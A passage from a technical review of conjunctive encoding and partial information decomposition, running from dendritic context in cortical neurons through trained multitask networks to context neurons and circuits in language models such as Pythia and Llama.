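The effect of baclofen depends much less on the definition. Baclofen significantly reduces synergy under all five definitions. The soma also has more unique information than the dendrite in every neuron under all five, and baclofen widens the median gap from 45% to 75% of the joint information.

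The measured effect of baclofen on shared information depended on the definition used. Shared information fell significantly under BROJA, $I_{\text{dep}}$ and $I_{\text{ccs}}$, did not change significantly under $I_{\text{pm}}$, and rose significantly under $I_{\text{sx}}$. The same recordings could therefore support opposite conclusions about redundancy.

The agreement among the five definitions is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, because the data alone fix both the difference between the unique parts and synergy minus shared information. Baclofen reduced the median of synergy minus shared information from 27% to 14% of the joint information. Each definition has to account for that reduction through less synergy, more shared information, or both, and all five attribute at least part of it to less synergy. Kay and colleagues recommend BROJA, $I_{\text{dep}}$ and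 $I_{\text{ccs}}$ for data of this kind because their results are similar and fit what physiologists already know about these neurons. This is a sensible choice, although similar results don't make any of the three correct.

### Context that amplifies without being transmitted

Calling the dendritic current "context" is an interpretation based on the anatomical division, described earlier, between the basal dendrites near the soma and the apical dendrites, which receive signals from higher cortical areas. In *Implications of Information Theory for Computational Modeling of Schizophrenia*, Silverstein, Wibral and Phillips (2017) use the separate sites for driving and contextual input to connect the physiology of single neurons with failures of context processing and cognitive control in schizophrenia. This connection requires the apical input to adjust the response to the main signal without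 becoming a separate message.

Kay and colleagues give four criteria for this behaviour, which they call cooperative context-sensitivity:

1. The output can transmit information about the drive without any context.
2. The output can't transmit information about the context without any drive.
3. The output carries unique information about the drive but little or none about the context, and there is synergy, or shared information that the neuron itself produces.
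4. Context strengthens the transmission of information about a weak drive, and the synergy and shared information decrease as the drive gets stronger.

Kay and colleagues tested the criteria mainly on a detailed computer model of a layer 5 neuron. The data came from a simulation that varied the number of active basal synapses from 0 to 300 and of active apical synapses from 0 to 200, both in steps of ten, giving 651 combinations. They treated all combinations as equally likely and grouped the spike counts into 0, 1–2 and 3–4. Each combination occurred once, so the two inputs together determine the output completely and give 1.54 bits of information about it. Under any definition without negative parts, at least 41% of this information must be synergy. Under BROJA, 38% comes from the basal input alone and none from the apical input alone, while under $I_{\text{dep}}$ and $I_{\text{ccs}}$ the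 apical input alone provides about 5% and 6%, respectively.

The model strictly meets the first two criteria. Basal input alone produces spikes once about 160 synapses are active, and apical input alone never does. But with only 30 to 50 basal synapses active, the neuron fires whenever at least 110 apical synapses are active too. So when basal input is weak, the supposed context can determine whether the neuron fires.

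In the real neurons, the second criterion probably fails for strong dendritic currents. In the equation that Schulz and colleagues fitted, the neuron fires without any somatic current once the dendritic current reaches $I_{\text{thr}}/D$, or about 980 pA for the average values. Some of the dendritic currents in the main experiment peaked at 1,500 pA.

Whether the third criterion holds depends heavily on the PID definition. In the recorded neurons, the median unique information about the dendritic current is 0.7% under BROJA and 10.3% under $I_{\text{dep}}$. In the model, BROJA meets the criterion over the widest range of inputs, $I_{\text{dep}}$ and $I_{\text{ccs}}$ over a narrower one, $I_{\text{pm}}$ mainly when the basal input is strong, and $I_{\text{sx}}$ never. Without baclofen, the dendritic current alone gave a median of 16% of the joint information in the recorded neurons, a figure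 that doesn't involve PID. Under BROJA, nearly all of this information is shared rather than unique, but an observer who knew only the spike count could still learn something about the dendritic current.

To test the fourth criterion, Kay and colleagues held the range of apical input fixed and widened the range of basal input. With an apical range of 0–100 synapses, widening the basal range from 0–130 to 0–150 increased the combined percentage of all parts other than unique apical information under BROJA, $I_{\text{dep}}$, $I_{\text{ccs}}$ and $I_{\text{sx}}$. With still wider basal ranges, the synergy and shared information generally decreased. These results only partly support the criterion. The parts always add up to 100%, so the increase only means that the unique apical share fell. It doesn't show that context increased the number of bits about a weak drive. Testing that would require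 comparing the same basal inputs with and without apical input.

The roles can also be reversed in the same model. When Kay and colleagues restricted the basal input to 140 synapses or fewer, the apical input had more unique information than the basal input under BROJA. Once the range included 150, the basal input had more. The switch happened at the same point for every range of apical input and under all five definitions. Basal input below this level rarely makes the neuron fire by itself, so firing depends more on the apical input.

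Kay and colleagues conclude that apical input mainly amplifies, which seems right for the moderate and strong basal inputs in their data. When basal input is weak, apical input would be better described as the drive. Anatomy alone therefore can't determine which signal is "input" and which is "context", even in a neuron that receives the two at clearly separate sites.

### From a current to a rule

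Injecting currents is still the cleanest way to test for conjunctive encoding in a real neuron. The experimenter controls both currents and can test each strength of one with each strength of the other, so neither is confounded with factors like difficulty, motivation or reaction time. If a channel seems responsible for the synergy, the experimenter can block it with a drug and measure the synergy again using the same combinations.

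The drawback is that the inputs are artificial. Real synapses are spread over many branches, while the electrodes delivered current at two points. The current through a synapse also changes as the dendrite depolarises. Many synapses pass less current, which would weaken the interaction, but one common type of receptor passes more, which would strengthen it. Schulz and colleagues expect the overall effect to be similarly strong under natural conditions, but their experiment can't establish this. The decomposition also depends on which currents the experimenters chose, as the reversal in the simulated neuron illustrates. The figure of 49% unique to the soma applies to these neurons with this set of currents, and the mixture in a living rat might be different.

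When the context is a rule that an animal has to keep in mind, the experimenter can't control it directly. The analyst labels each trial by the on-screen cue for the rule, but the neuron responds to whatever state the cue produced in the animal. Suppose the exclusive-or unit from the macaque task follows the colour that the monkey remembers, and the monkey remembers the wrong colour on a fifth of trials. If the analyst sorts the trials by the colour on the screen, the cell means are 6.8 and 3.2 instead of 8 and 2. The interaction variance drops to 36% of its true value and the synergy drops from one bit to 0.28 bits, although the neuron still combines shape and remembered colour just as reliably.

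Analysing only correct trials reduces this problem, because the monkey is more likely to have applied the right rule on those trials. But a monkey can be correct by luck, and excluding errors can leave some combinations of stimulus and rule with far fewer trials than others. The opposite error is also possible. If one rule makes the animal more alert, and alertness increases a neuron's response to every stimulus by the same percentage, the neuron will show an interaction between stimulus and rule without receiving any signal about the rule.

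Behaving animals also provide much less data for a PID. At the minimum that Dang and colleagues set for their interaction test, a neuron has 108 responses: six for each of nine locations in each of two presentations. With three bins of activity, the joint table has 54 entries, so the rule of four samples per entry from the previous section would require 216 responses. With only 108, a neuron unrelated to the task would appear to carry about 0.23 bits, more than a quarter of what the two currents provided in the rat neurons. Merging the nine locations into three would reduce the requirement to 72 responses, but the coarser labels could distort the results.

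## Networks trained on tasks with labelled inputs and contexts

In an artificial network, the context signal is a number that the analyst can read, set or switch off, and only computing time limits the number of samples. Some researchers have built neurons with a separate input for context. Others have trained ordinary networks on many tasks, with a signal that indicates which task to perform. Most of these studies measure something related to conjunctive encoding, but few test for it directly, so their results depend heavily on which variables the researchers used as sources and target.

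### Neurons that learn from their own information

Makkeh and colleagues call their networks "infomorphic", from "information" and "morphous", because the information that the neurons process shapes them directly. From the two weighted sums described earlier, the receptive $R$ and the contextual $C$, each neuron calculates its probability of outputting 1 rather than $-1$. This probability is $\sigma(A(R,C))$, where $A$ is a function that the researchers choose for each task. During training, the neuron adjusts its weights to increase

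$$G = \Gamma_R U_R + \Gamma_C U_C + \Gamma_{\text{Sh}}\,\mathrm{Sh} + \Gamma_{\text{Syn}}\,\mathrm{Syn} + \Gamma_H H(Y \mid R, C).$$

The first four terms are PID parts under $I_{\text{sx}}$, with the two sums as sources and the neuron's output as the target. The last term is the randomness remaining in the output when both sums are known. The researchers fix the five coefficients in advance, so they know exactly what each neuron is trained to maximise.

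The decomposition is well defined here because a two-valued output carries at most one bit. The formula gives the probability of each output exactly, so one needs the data only to estimate how often each combination of sums occurs. Makkeh and colleagues had to sort the sums into bins because they had no differentiable PID measure for a mixture of discrete and continuous variables. The parts therefore depend on the bins, and the learning rule leaves out the effect of a sum moving from one bin to another.

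In the first of three tasks, ten neurons learned to recognise handwritten digits. Each received all 784 pixels as its receptive input and, as its contextual input, a signal for whether the image showed its assigned digit. The coefficient was 1 for shared information, 0.1 for each of the other three parts and 0 for the remaining randomness. The 0.1 coefficients helped prevent neurons from always giving the same output. When tested with the contextual input set to zero, the network was right 89.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. It could not have done better, because without context each neuron's formula reduces to logistic regression.

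The sources and target are the ones that a test for conjunctive encoding would use, but this goal mainly rewards shared information. A neuron that detects its digit has high shared information because the image and the label agree, not because it responds to particular combinations of them.

The second task used images of eight horizontal bars, each present half the time. Eight neurons received the image as receptive input and one another's previous outputs as contextual input. The goal contained only unique receptive information. Almost every neuron learned a different bar. In rare failures, two neurons learned the same bar, and both then had low unique and high shared information.

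On average, the receptive input added nearly 1.0 bit of information about a neuron's output beyond what the context gave, but only 0.77 bits of this was unique and the rest was synergy. Makkeh and colleagues attribute the shortfall in unique information mostly to incomplete learning and weak interference between neurons. The definition may also contribute. Suppose a neuron copies its bar perfectly and ignores an independent context with two equally common values. Under $I_{\text{sx}}$, it has 0.58 bits of unique input information and 0.42 bits of synergy. An exclusive-or neuron has the same 0.42 bits of synergy, so synergy under this definition can't distinguish a conjunctive unit from one that ignores the context.

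In the third task, 100 neurons learned to store patterns. Each neuron received one element of a pattern as receptive input and the activity of the other 99 as contextual input, with the same coefficients as in the digit task. Starting from an uncorrupted pattern, the network could hold 35 patterns, compared with 14 for a Hopfield network, the classic model of this kind of memory.

The contextual input was a label in the digit task, information about what other neurons encoded in the bar task, and a stored memory that took over when the external input disappeared in the third task. None of these is a rule that changes the correct response to an input. All three tasks show that a neuron can learn useful behaviour from a goal stated in PID terms, but they provide little evidence about how it would represent such a rule.

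In the digit network, the researchers decided which neuron would learn which digit. If every neuron in a hidden layer instead received the whole label and maximised shared information, many would learn the same thing. Schneider and colleagues addressed this by adding a third, lateral input from neurons in the same layer, which gives the decomposition 18 parts. By reasoning about the task, they derived the goal of maximising one part, the information that the image and the label each provide but the lateral input does not. They also let a search procedure choose the coefficients, and report that their networks can perform comparably to ones trained by backpropagation, the standard method. The main goal is again a form of shared information rather than synergy.

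### Task variance in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks trained on many tasks are closer to the monkey experiments, because a task cue changes what the network has to do with a stimulus. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) revisited a well-known set of such tasks from a 2019 study by Yang, Joglekar and colleagues. Saha and colleagues' 256-unit networks learned 11 tasks, with more than 95% accuracy on each. They focused on two tasks that have little in common. In "Anti", the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In "DM1", it reports the direction of the stronger of two stimuli.

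The 2019 study introduced a measure called fractional task variance to determine whether a unit is specialised for one of two tasks. For unit $i$ and tasks $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i) - \mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)}{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i) + \mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i)$ is the variance of the unit's activation across trials of task $A$. The result is 1 if the unit varies only in task $A$, $-1$ if it varies only in task $B$, and 0 if it varies equally in both. Saha and colleagues called a unit specialised if the absolute value was above 0.5, which means that its variance was more than three times as large in one task as in the other. By this criterion, 74% of units were specialised in networks with softplus units, which are a smooth version of rectified units. In networks with tanh units, only 30% were.

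This measure is related to conjunctive encoding but doesn't test for it directly, and it has no information sources or target. If we treat colour as the task in the earlier macaque tables, the gating unit has an FTV of 1, because shape affects it only after blue. The input-only, additive and exclusive-or units all have an FTV of 0, because shape causes the same amount of variation after either colour. So when both tasks use the same stimuli and noise is equal, a specialised unit must be conjunctive, but an unspecialised one may or may not be.

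However, the 74% figure can't be converted into a count of conjunctive units. Anti trials have one stimulus and DM1 trials have two, so the data are not crossed, and the stimuli could account for some of the difference in variance.

### What a change of basis recovers

Yang and colleagues found few specialised units in tanh networks and concluded that these networks lack modular structure. Saha and colleagues tested this by searching for groups of directions in activation space, where each direction can be a weighted combination of many units. They trained one group to be sufficient for Anti and another for DM1. They then ran the network with one group removed at every time step and measured the network's accuracy on both tasks.

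Their separation score is the smaller of the two intended losses of accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative scores set to zero. For example, suppose removing the Anti group lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on Anti and 10 on DM1, and removing the DM1 group lowers it by 50 on DM1 and 5 on Anti. The score is then $0.50 - 0.10 = 0.40$.

| What was removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
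|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In tanh networks, removing the units that seemed specialised for one task hurt performance on the other so much that it gave no separation. Searching for a better choice of units raised the score only to 0.08. Rotating the space first gave a clear separation, and a general linear map, which can also stretch the space and use directions that aren't perpendicular, gave a larger one.

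A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have, but several controls make this unlikely. When two tasks shared most of their computation, the best score was about 0.05 in softplus networks and close to zero in tanh networks. In a different set of ten networks, learned maps averaged 0.26, while random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled targets averaged 0.01. But the main result comes from one pair of tasks, chosen because they need different computations.

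Those ten networks performed a task with a clearer division between input and context. They received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue determined which one they had to report. A linear map separated the two computations, but individual units and a rotation did not. When the map assigned 15 directions to each computation, removing the motion directions lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and had little effect on colour, and removing the colour directions did the reverse.

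Saha and colleagues also used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence. This direction explained 77% of the variance in that evidence, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a per cent. A variable can therefore be easy to read from a direction that accuracy barely depends on. Similarly, a unit with a large interaction between input and context may contribute little to the network's accuracy.

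### Counting units along different axes

A change of basis can also change how many units count as conjunctive. Take the input-only and exclusive-or units from the macaque tables, and subtract their average of 5 from each activation. Now replace them with half their sum and half their difference, which, apart from scale and sign, is a rotation by 45 degrees:

| Activation | Square after blue | Square after green | Diamond after blue | Diamond after green | FTV |
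|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Half the sum | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the difference | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

The original pair contains one conjunctive unit and no specialised units. In the new pair, both units are conjunctive and specialised, one for trials after blue and the other for trials after green. A linear readout can produce the same outputs from either pair. A rotation preserves a population's total interaction variance but can move it from one unit to another.

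Individual units still matter, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately and an experimenter can remove them one at a time. Reporting that a particular unit is conjunctive is therefore reasonable. But the number of conjunctive or specialised units may partly reflect how the corresponding population structure aligns with individual units, so a low count doesn't establish that the population lacks that structure.

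### Synergy between neurons

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, used a PID to study how small networks change as they learn more tasks. They mainly used pairs of neurons in a layer as sources and the whole next layer as the target, so their synergy does not measure the information that input and context provide together about one unit. They reported synergy as a share of mutual information, mainly under MMI, and found similar results with $I_{\min}$.

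In one experiment, recurrent networks learned pairs of decision tasks that involved comparing two stimuli. The stimuli arrived through one of two sets of inputs, called modalities, and some tasks also required ignoring stimuli in the other modality. Training on the two tasks in sequence or in alternation gave similar synergy when both tasks used the same modality. When the tasks used different modalities, alternating between them gave higher accuracy and more synergy than training in sequence, and networks trained in sequence tended to forget the first task.

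In another experiment, simulated agents learned to choose a direction from the types of wall around them. Synergy rose when the agents moved from a two-input exclusive-or rule to a three-input one, even though they didn't master the three-input rule. Synergy did not rise when the new task only required walking further.

Proca and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that synergy supports flexible use of several sources of information. A simpler explanation is also possible, because under the definitions they used, representing two modalities instead of one could by itself raise the measured synergy. Suppose one neuron carries a bit about the first modality, another carries an independent bit about the second, and the next layer preserves both. MMI and $I_{\min}$ count half of this information as synergy, as in the earlier four-level example. If both neurons carried the same bit,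 there would be no synergy. BROJA would assign the two independent bits to the unique parts, so repeating the analysis with it would help distinguish these explanations.

Proca and colleagues also removed neurons from networks trained on simple logic tasks. They ranked neurons by their average synergy with others in the same layer, then removed them one by one from the top or bottom of the ranking. Removing the most synergistic neurons first reduced accuracy more than removing the least synergistic first, especially when the task was exclusive-or. Inactive neurons could account for some of this difference. A neuron that always outputs zero adds no information beyond what its partner provides, so its synergy under MMI is zero, and removing it does not reduce accuracy. The researchers list greater information content as one possible reason why synergistic neurons matter more. Comparing neurons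 that carry equal amounts of information would test this explanation.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, increased the share of redundant information in the hidden layers, plausibly because a network can't rely on information that disappears whenever one neuron is off. Networks that only had to copy one input could then lose more than half their neurons without performing worse, but exclusive-or networks remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons.

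The paper predicts, but doesn't test, that neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity are synergistic and that purely selective neurons carry mainly unique and redundant information. The two-modality example counts against this prediction, because both neurons are purely selective and their MMI synergy is high.

Ehrlich and colleagues used neurons as sources too, but their target was the correct class label. They asked how many neurons one must observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. They call this number representational complexity. For two neurons it is

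$$1 + \frac{\mathrm{Syn}}{I(T;S_1,S_2)},$$

where $T$ is the label and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the neurons. It equals 1 if all the information is available from single neurons and 2 if all of it is synergy.

Their quantised classifiers had only four or eight activation levels per neuron. One network, which classified handwritten digits, narrowed to layers of five neurons because the number of PID parts grows from 7,579 with five sources to more than 7.8 million with six. Its accuracy was 99.9% on the training images and 95.1% on new ones. Complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. A larger network, which classified photographs, showed a similar trend after an initial plateau.

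Ehrlich and colleagues followed networks as they learned a single classification task, with a different target and a different definition of synergy, so their result doesn't contradict the increase that Proca and colleagues found. It also doesn't mean that units became less conjunctive. A neuron might identify a class by itself because it responds only to a particular combination of features. The complexity of the label information would then be low because the neuron is conjunctive.

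Ehrlich and colleagues also warn against analysing a small sample of neurons from a layer, because information that seems to require two of the sampled neurons might be available from a single neuron outside the sample. This concern applies to averages over pairs, although Proca and colleagues found that decompositions of whole layers responded to dropout and task much as those averages did.

### Checking an analysis against a known formula

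When the formula for a unit is known, the analyst can check whether a test gives the right answer. The infomorphic neurons for digits and bars used

$$A = R\,[0.5 + \sigma(2RC)] = R\,[1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(RC)],$$

which is the modulatory function $M_3$ from Kay and Phillips with half the effect of context. The factor in brackets stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so context can weaken or strengthen the drive but never reverse it. Whatever goal the neuron pursues, it can't compute the exclusive-or of the signs of its two sums.

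The formula also reveals a possible mistake in an interaction test. These are the neuron's probabilities of outputting 1:

| Drive | $C = -1$ | $C = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $R = -1$ | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| $R = 1$ | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| $R = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $R = 2$ | 0.74 | 0.95 |

An analyst who used drives of $-1$ and 1 would find that context adds 0.15 in both cases and wrongly conclude that the neuron is additive. With drives of 0 and 2, context adds nothing in one case and 0.21 in the other. Testing several strengths of each variable avoids this mistake.

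### Planting a conjunctive unit

For most trained networks, nobody knows in advance which units are conjunctive. The analyst can test the whole procedure, from labelling to correction for multiple tests, by inserting units whose responses are known. This extends the common practice of checking a method on cases where the correct result is known. Ehrlich and colleagues applied their measure to small artificial codes before using it on networks. Saha and colleagues checked that their method failed to separate an image's exact content from its digit category, which is the correct result because the content determines the category.

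Suppose the network has signals $S$ and $C$ for the input and the context, each 0 or 1. Two rectified units are enough to plant a small circuit:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, S + C - 1), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, S + C - 2h_1).$$

The first unit is active only when both signals are 1, so it is a gating unit. The second unit receives both signals and the first unit's output. It is active when exactly one signal is 1, so it is an exclusive-or unit. If the network has no clean signals of this kind, the analyst can calculate the values from the labels and write them into spare units.

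The test should also include units that are not conjunctive. The table gives the expected results for noise-free units with two balanced inputs and contexts. Activations are for the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the input first, and synergy is in bits:

| Planted unit | Activations | Interaction share | BROJA synergy | $I_{\text{sx}}$ synergy | FTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
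| Sum | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Gating | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0 |

Only the interaction separates the two conjunctive units from the other two. BROJA synergy misclassifies the sum unit, as before. A procedure that relies on task variance would find the gating unit but miss the exclusive-or unit.

Noise-free planted units are too easy to detect, so the analyst should add realistic variation, for example by subtracting an existing unit's cell means from its responses and adding what remains to the planted responses. The analyst can then shrink the planted interaction until the procedure starts to miss it. With normal noise and 100 samples in each of four cells, the F test at a threshold of 0.05 has about an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that shifts each cell mean by 0.14 within-cell standard deviations.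 At the stricter threshold of 0.000005, used to test 10,000 units, the shift must be about 0.27 for the same chance of detection. If the procedure finds no conjunctive units, the size at which it starts to miss planted interactions indicates how large an interaction it could have missed.

To test claims that the network uses a conjunctive unit, the analyst can add two such units with identical responses. The first affects the output through known weights, and the second has outgoing weights of zero. An analysis based only on activations can't distinguish them, but only removing the first should change the output.

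A final variation is to rotate the recorded activations at random before analysing them. In a layer of 256 units, each unit then carries on average 1/256 of the planted interaction's variance, so the interaction's amplitude in a typical unit is about a sixteenth of the original. If the planted interaction was one standard deviation and the noise is similar in every direction, that amplitude is about 0.06 standard deviations, well below the detection limit of 0.14. A population method should still find the interaction, because the rotation only spreads it across the units.

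## Language models, where the context is part of the input

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The instruction, the earlier text and the current token are all part of that sequence, with no separate cue for the task. The analyst therefore has to decide which part of the text to call the input and which to call the context, and this choice can change whether a unit counts as conjunctive.

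### How earlier text reaches a unit

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector $h$, which starts as a representation of the current token alone. Attention layers add information from earlier positions, and feedforward layers add nonlinear functions of the vector itself. A hidden neuron in a feedforward layer computes

$$Y = \sigma(w \cdot \gamma(h) + b),$$

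where $w$ and $b$ are its weights and bias, $\gamma$ rescales the vector to a standard size, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function similar to rectification.

The weighted sum inside $\sigma$ is usually not additive in the current token and the earlier text. The current token affects how much attention takes from each earlier position, so the same earlier text can contribute differently depending on the token. The rescaling also mixes the two. Suppose the token contributes a component of length 3 and the earlier text contributes one of length 4 at right angles to it. The whole vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the token's component to 0.6. Without the earlier text, that component would be 1. Context has weakened the response to the token, although no upstream unit detected a combination of the two. Testing the weighted sum therefore reveals less about where an interaction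 originates than it would in a simple rectified network.

The split between input and context has a clear causal meaning when the input is the current token and the context is everything before it. In a model that generates text from left to right, activity at earlier positions cannot depend on later tokens, so an analyst can change the current token without changing the activity that represents the context. An instruction and the passage that follows it are harder to separate, because the model processes the passage after the instruction and activity at the passage's tokens may already reflect both.

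Some models have units that can serve as a negative control, such as the neurons in the first feedforward layer of Pythia, a family of openly available models. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that these neurons depend only on the current token, because their layer runs in parallel with the first attention layer. If an analysis finds that the token and earlier text interact in these neurons, something is wrong with the analysis. A likely cause is a broad input label that covers different tokens in different contexts.

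### One unit, three kinds of context

The words "die" and "in" occur in both English and German, although "die" is a verb in English and usually means "the" in German. Consider an invented unit with an activation of 4 for "die" in German text and 0 for everything else. The two numbers in each cell below are its mean activations in the two contexts:

| What the analyst calls context | "die" | "in" | Interaction share |
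|---|---|---|---|
| Language: German or English | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 33% |
| Instruction: translate or summarise, German text only | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0% |
| Previous token: "und" or "and", text in both languages | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 33% |
| Previous token: "und" or "oder", German text only | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0% |

This is a gating unit when the context is defined as the language, but it responds only to the input when the context is defined as the task instruction. The previous token's apparent effect in the third row arises only because the token reveals the language, and the effect disappears when all the text is German.

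Each row correctly describes the unit for the data used, but none shows that the network uses "language" as a variable. The unit could equally be a detector of German articles, which would make it purely selective if the analyst labelled tokens by grammatical role instead of spelling. A claim about a language-model unit therefore has to name both variables and state what stayed fixed.

### Position and token in translation networks

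In an early study of this kind, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which predate the transformer, to translate United Nations text from English. They ranked neurons by how strongly their activity correlated with that of a neuron in a separately trained network, on the theory that different networks would learn the same important properties. Erasing the 50 highest-ranked of 500 neurons lowered a standard translation score by 15–20 points, compared with 2–3 points for the 50 lowest-ranked.

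To find out what the important neurons represented, they calculated how much of each neuron's variance disappeared when they held the position in the sentence fixed, and did the same for the identity of the current token. These are some of the results for an English–Spanish network:

| Neuron | Explained by position | Explained by token |
|---|---|---|
| 464 | 92% | 10% |
| 342 | 88% | 7.9% |
| 260 | 0.71% | 94% |
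| 124 | 77% | 48% |

Neurons 464 and 342 mainly track position, and neuron 260 mainly tracks the token. Neuron 124 appears to mix the two, but its percentages add up to 125%. Position and token are correlated in ordinary text, since some words tend to begin sentences and a full stop usually ends them, so the two percentages count some of the variance twice. As in the unbalanced example earlier, subtracting both shares from the total doesn't give the interaction. Neuron 342 has 4.1% left over, but its true interaction could be larger.

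The token percentages also have a baseline above zero. A word that occurs only once, for example, explains all the variance of its single sample. With $N$ samples and $K$ distinct words, the words would still explain about $(K-1)/(N-1)$ of the variance of a neuron unrelated to them. For 6,000 distinct words in 100,000 samples, that is 6%, so shares such as 7.9% may mean very little.

Bau and colleagues also found neurons that were active inside parentheses, and one that responded to numbers at the beginning of a sentence. If the number neuron does not respond to numbers elsewhere or to other words at the beginning, it is a gating unit for token type and position. The explained-variance figures could not have shown this, because each one covers a single variable.

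### Context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier to predict a label from at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, it finds the single neuron that best predicts the label. They applied it to more than 100 labels in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found "context neurons", which are active on most tokens of a particular kind of text, such as French, patents or code in the programming language Go.

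Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons help the model distinguish different uses of the same token. Many programming languages use the word "return", for example, and one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model is active on "return" only in Go. This doesn't establish conjunctive encoding, because a pure context unit that goes from 0 to 5 on every token whenever the text is Go would also be active on "return" only in Go. To show conjunctive encoding, the difference in the neuron's activation between Go and other languages has to vary from token to token by more than noise would explain. Gurnee and colleagues ranked tokens by the size of this difference, but noise in the averages would produce a ranking even for a pure context unit, so an interaction test is needed to tell whether the encoding is conjunctive.

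Some of the reported exceptions do suggest an interaction. The French neuron is also active on French names in text that isn't French. Suppose its activation is 5 for French names in either French or English text, 5 for other words in French text, and 0 for other words in English text. This pattern is the mirror image of a gating unit's and has the same interaction share, 33%. Many of the code neurons are also inactive inside comments, which suggests that "code" was too broad a label for the context.

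To find out whether the models use these neurons, the researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and measured the increase in loss, the model's average prediction error. In the 70-million-parameter model, this raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely changed it on other kinds of text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, the increase on French text was only 0.2%. Other neurons in the larger model may carry the same information, so the small effect of removing one doesn't mean that the model makes little use of the language.

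Gurnee and colleagues found the clearest conjunctive units in this study in a separate search for neurons that respond to compounds such as "social security" but not to either word in other pairs. This is the gating pattern, with the current token as the input and the previous token as the context. For each of 21 compounds, many neurons made the distinction almost perfectly. But when the researchers looked at much more text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated word sequences. A clean two-by-two table therefore establishes that a neuron combines these two tokens, but not that its function is to detect "social security". A later layer could resolve the ambiguity by adding up the activations of several such neurons, since the sum of three of them separated "social security" from the other combinations almost perfectly.

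### The German neuron

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied how a context neuron affects later layers. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, neuron 669 in layer 3 distinguishes German from English with an F1 score of 0.97. To remove this information, they fixed the neuron's activation at its average for English text. This raised the loss by more than 10% on German text and by more than 100% on a selected set of 189 three-token German sequences.

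The German neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens, and it also acts indirectly through later layers. To isolate the direct effect, the researchers removed the neuron's information while restoring everything in later layers to its original value. To isolate the indirect effect, they kept the neuron intact but gave the later layers the activations from the run without its information. For the selected sequences, the increase in loss came from the indirect effect. Quirke and colleagues conclude that later neurons recognise and continue common German sequences, but only when the German neuron is active.

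Here, the sequence is the input, and the German neuron's activation is the context that gates the later response. This is one of the better cases for conjunctive processing in a language model, because the researchers could set the context directly. But the conjunctive element may not be a single unit, because the researchers also remark that these sequence detectors are not aligned with individual neurons.

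The contrast between 10% and 100% exaggerates how selective the effect is. The researchers chose sequences on which removing the neuron greatly increased the loss, which they acknowledge is cherry-picking. They also required the original loss to be low, which inflates percentage increases. An increase of 0.3 is 10% of a loss of 3 but 100% of a loss of 0.3, so the same absolute effect could produce both figures.

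Pythia's saved checkpoints also show when the parts formed and began to work together. The model learned most of the sequences around checkpoint 10, and the German neuron reached an F1 score of 0.9 by checkpoint 13. Yet removing the neuron's information raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, and the effect grew gradually to more than 10% by checkpoint 100. The model could already predict the sequences without the neuron, so it is unclear why the model came to depend on it. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the gating stops unrelated text from partly triggering the sequence detectors.

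They also found 229 neurons that identified German with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most of these had no noticeable effect on the loss when removed.

### Neuron, direction or feature

Results like the compound-word neurons led many researchers to conclude that single neurons were too tangled to interpret. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a small number of active "features" from a much larger set. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges this move because earlier comparisons represented the neurons by the output of the whole feedforward layer, after the layer's last set of weights had mixed them. Using the hidden neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of assigning credit, about 200 neurons were enough to account almost completely for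 how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. This circuit is about as compact as one made of autoencoder features.

The study also traced how the chat version of this model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 influential neurons, the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

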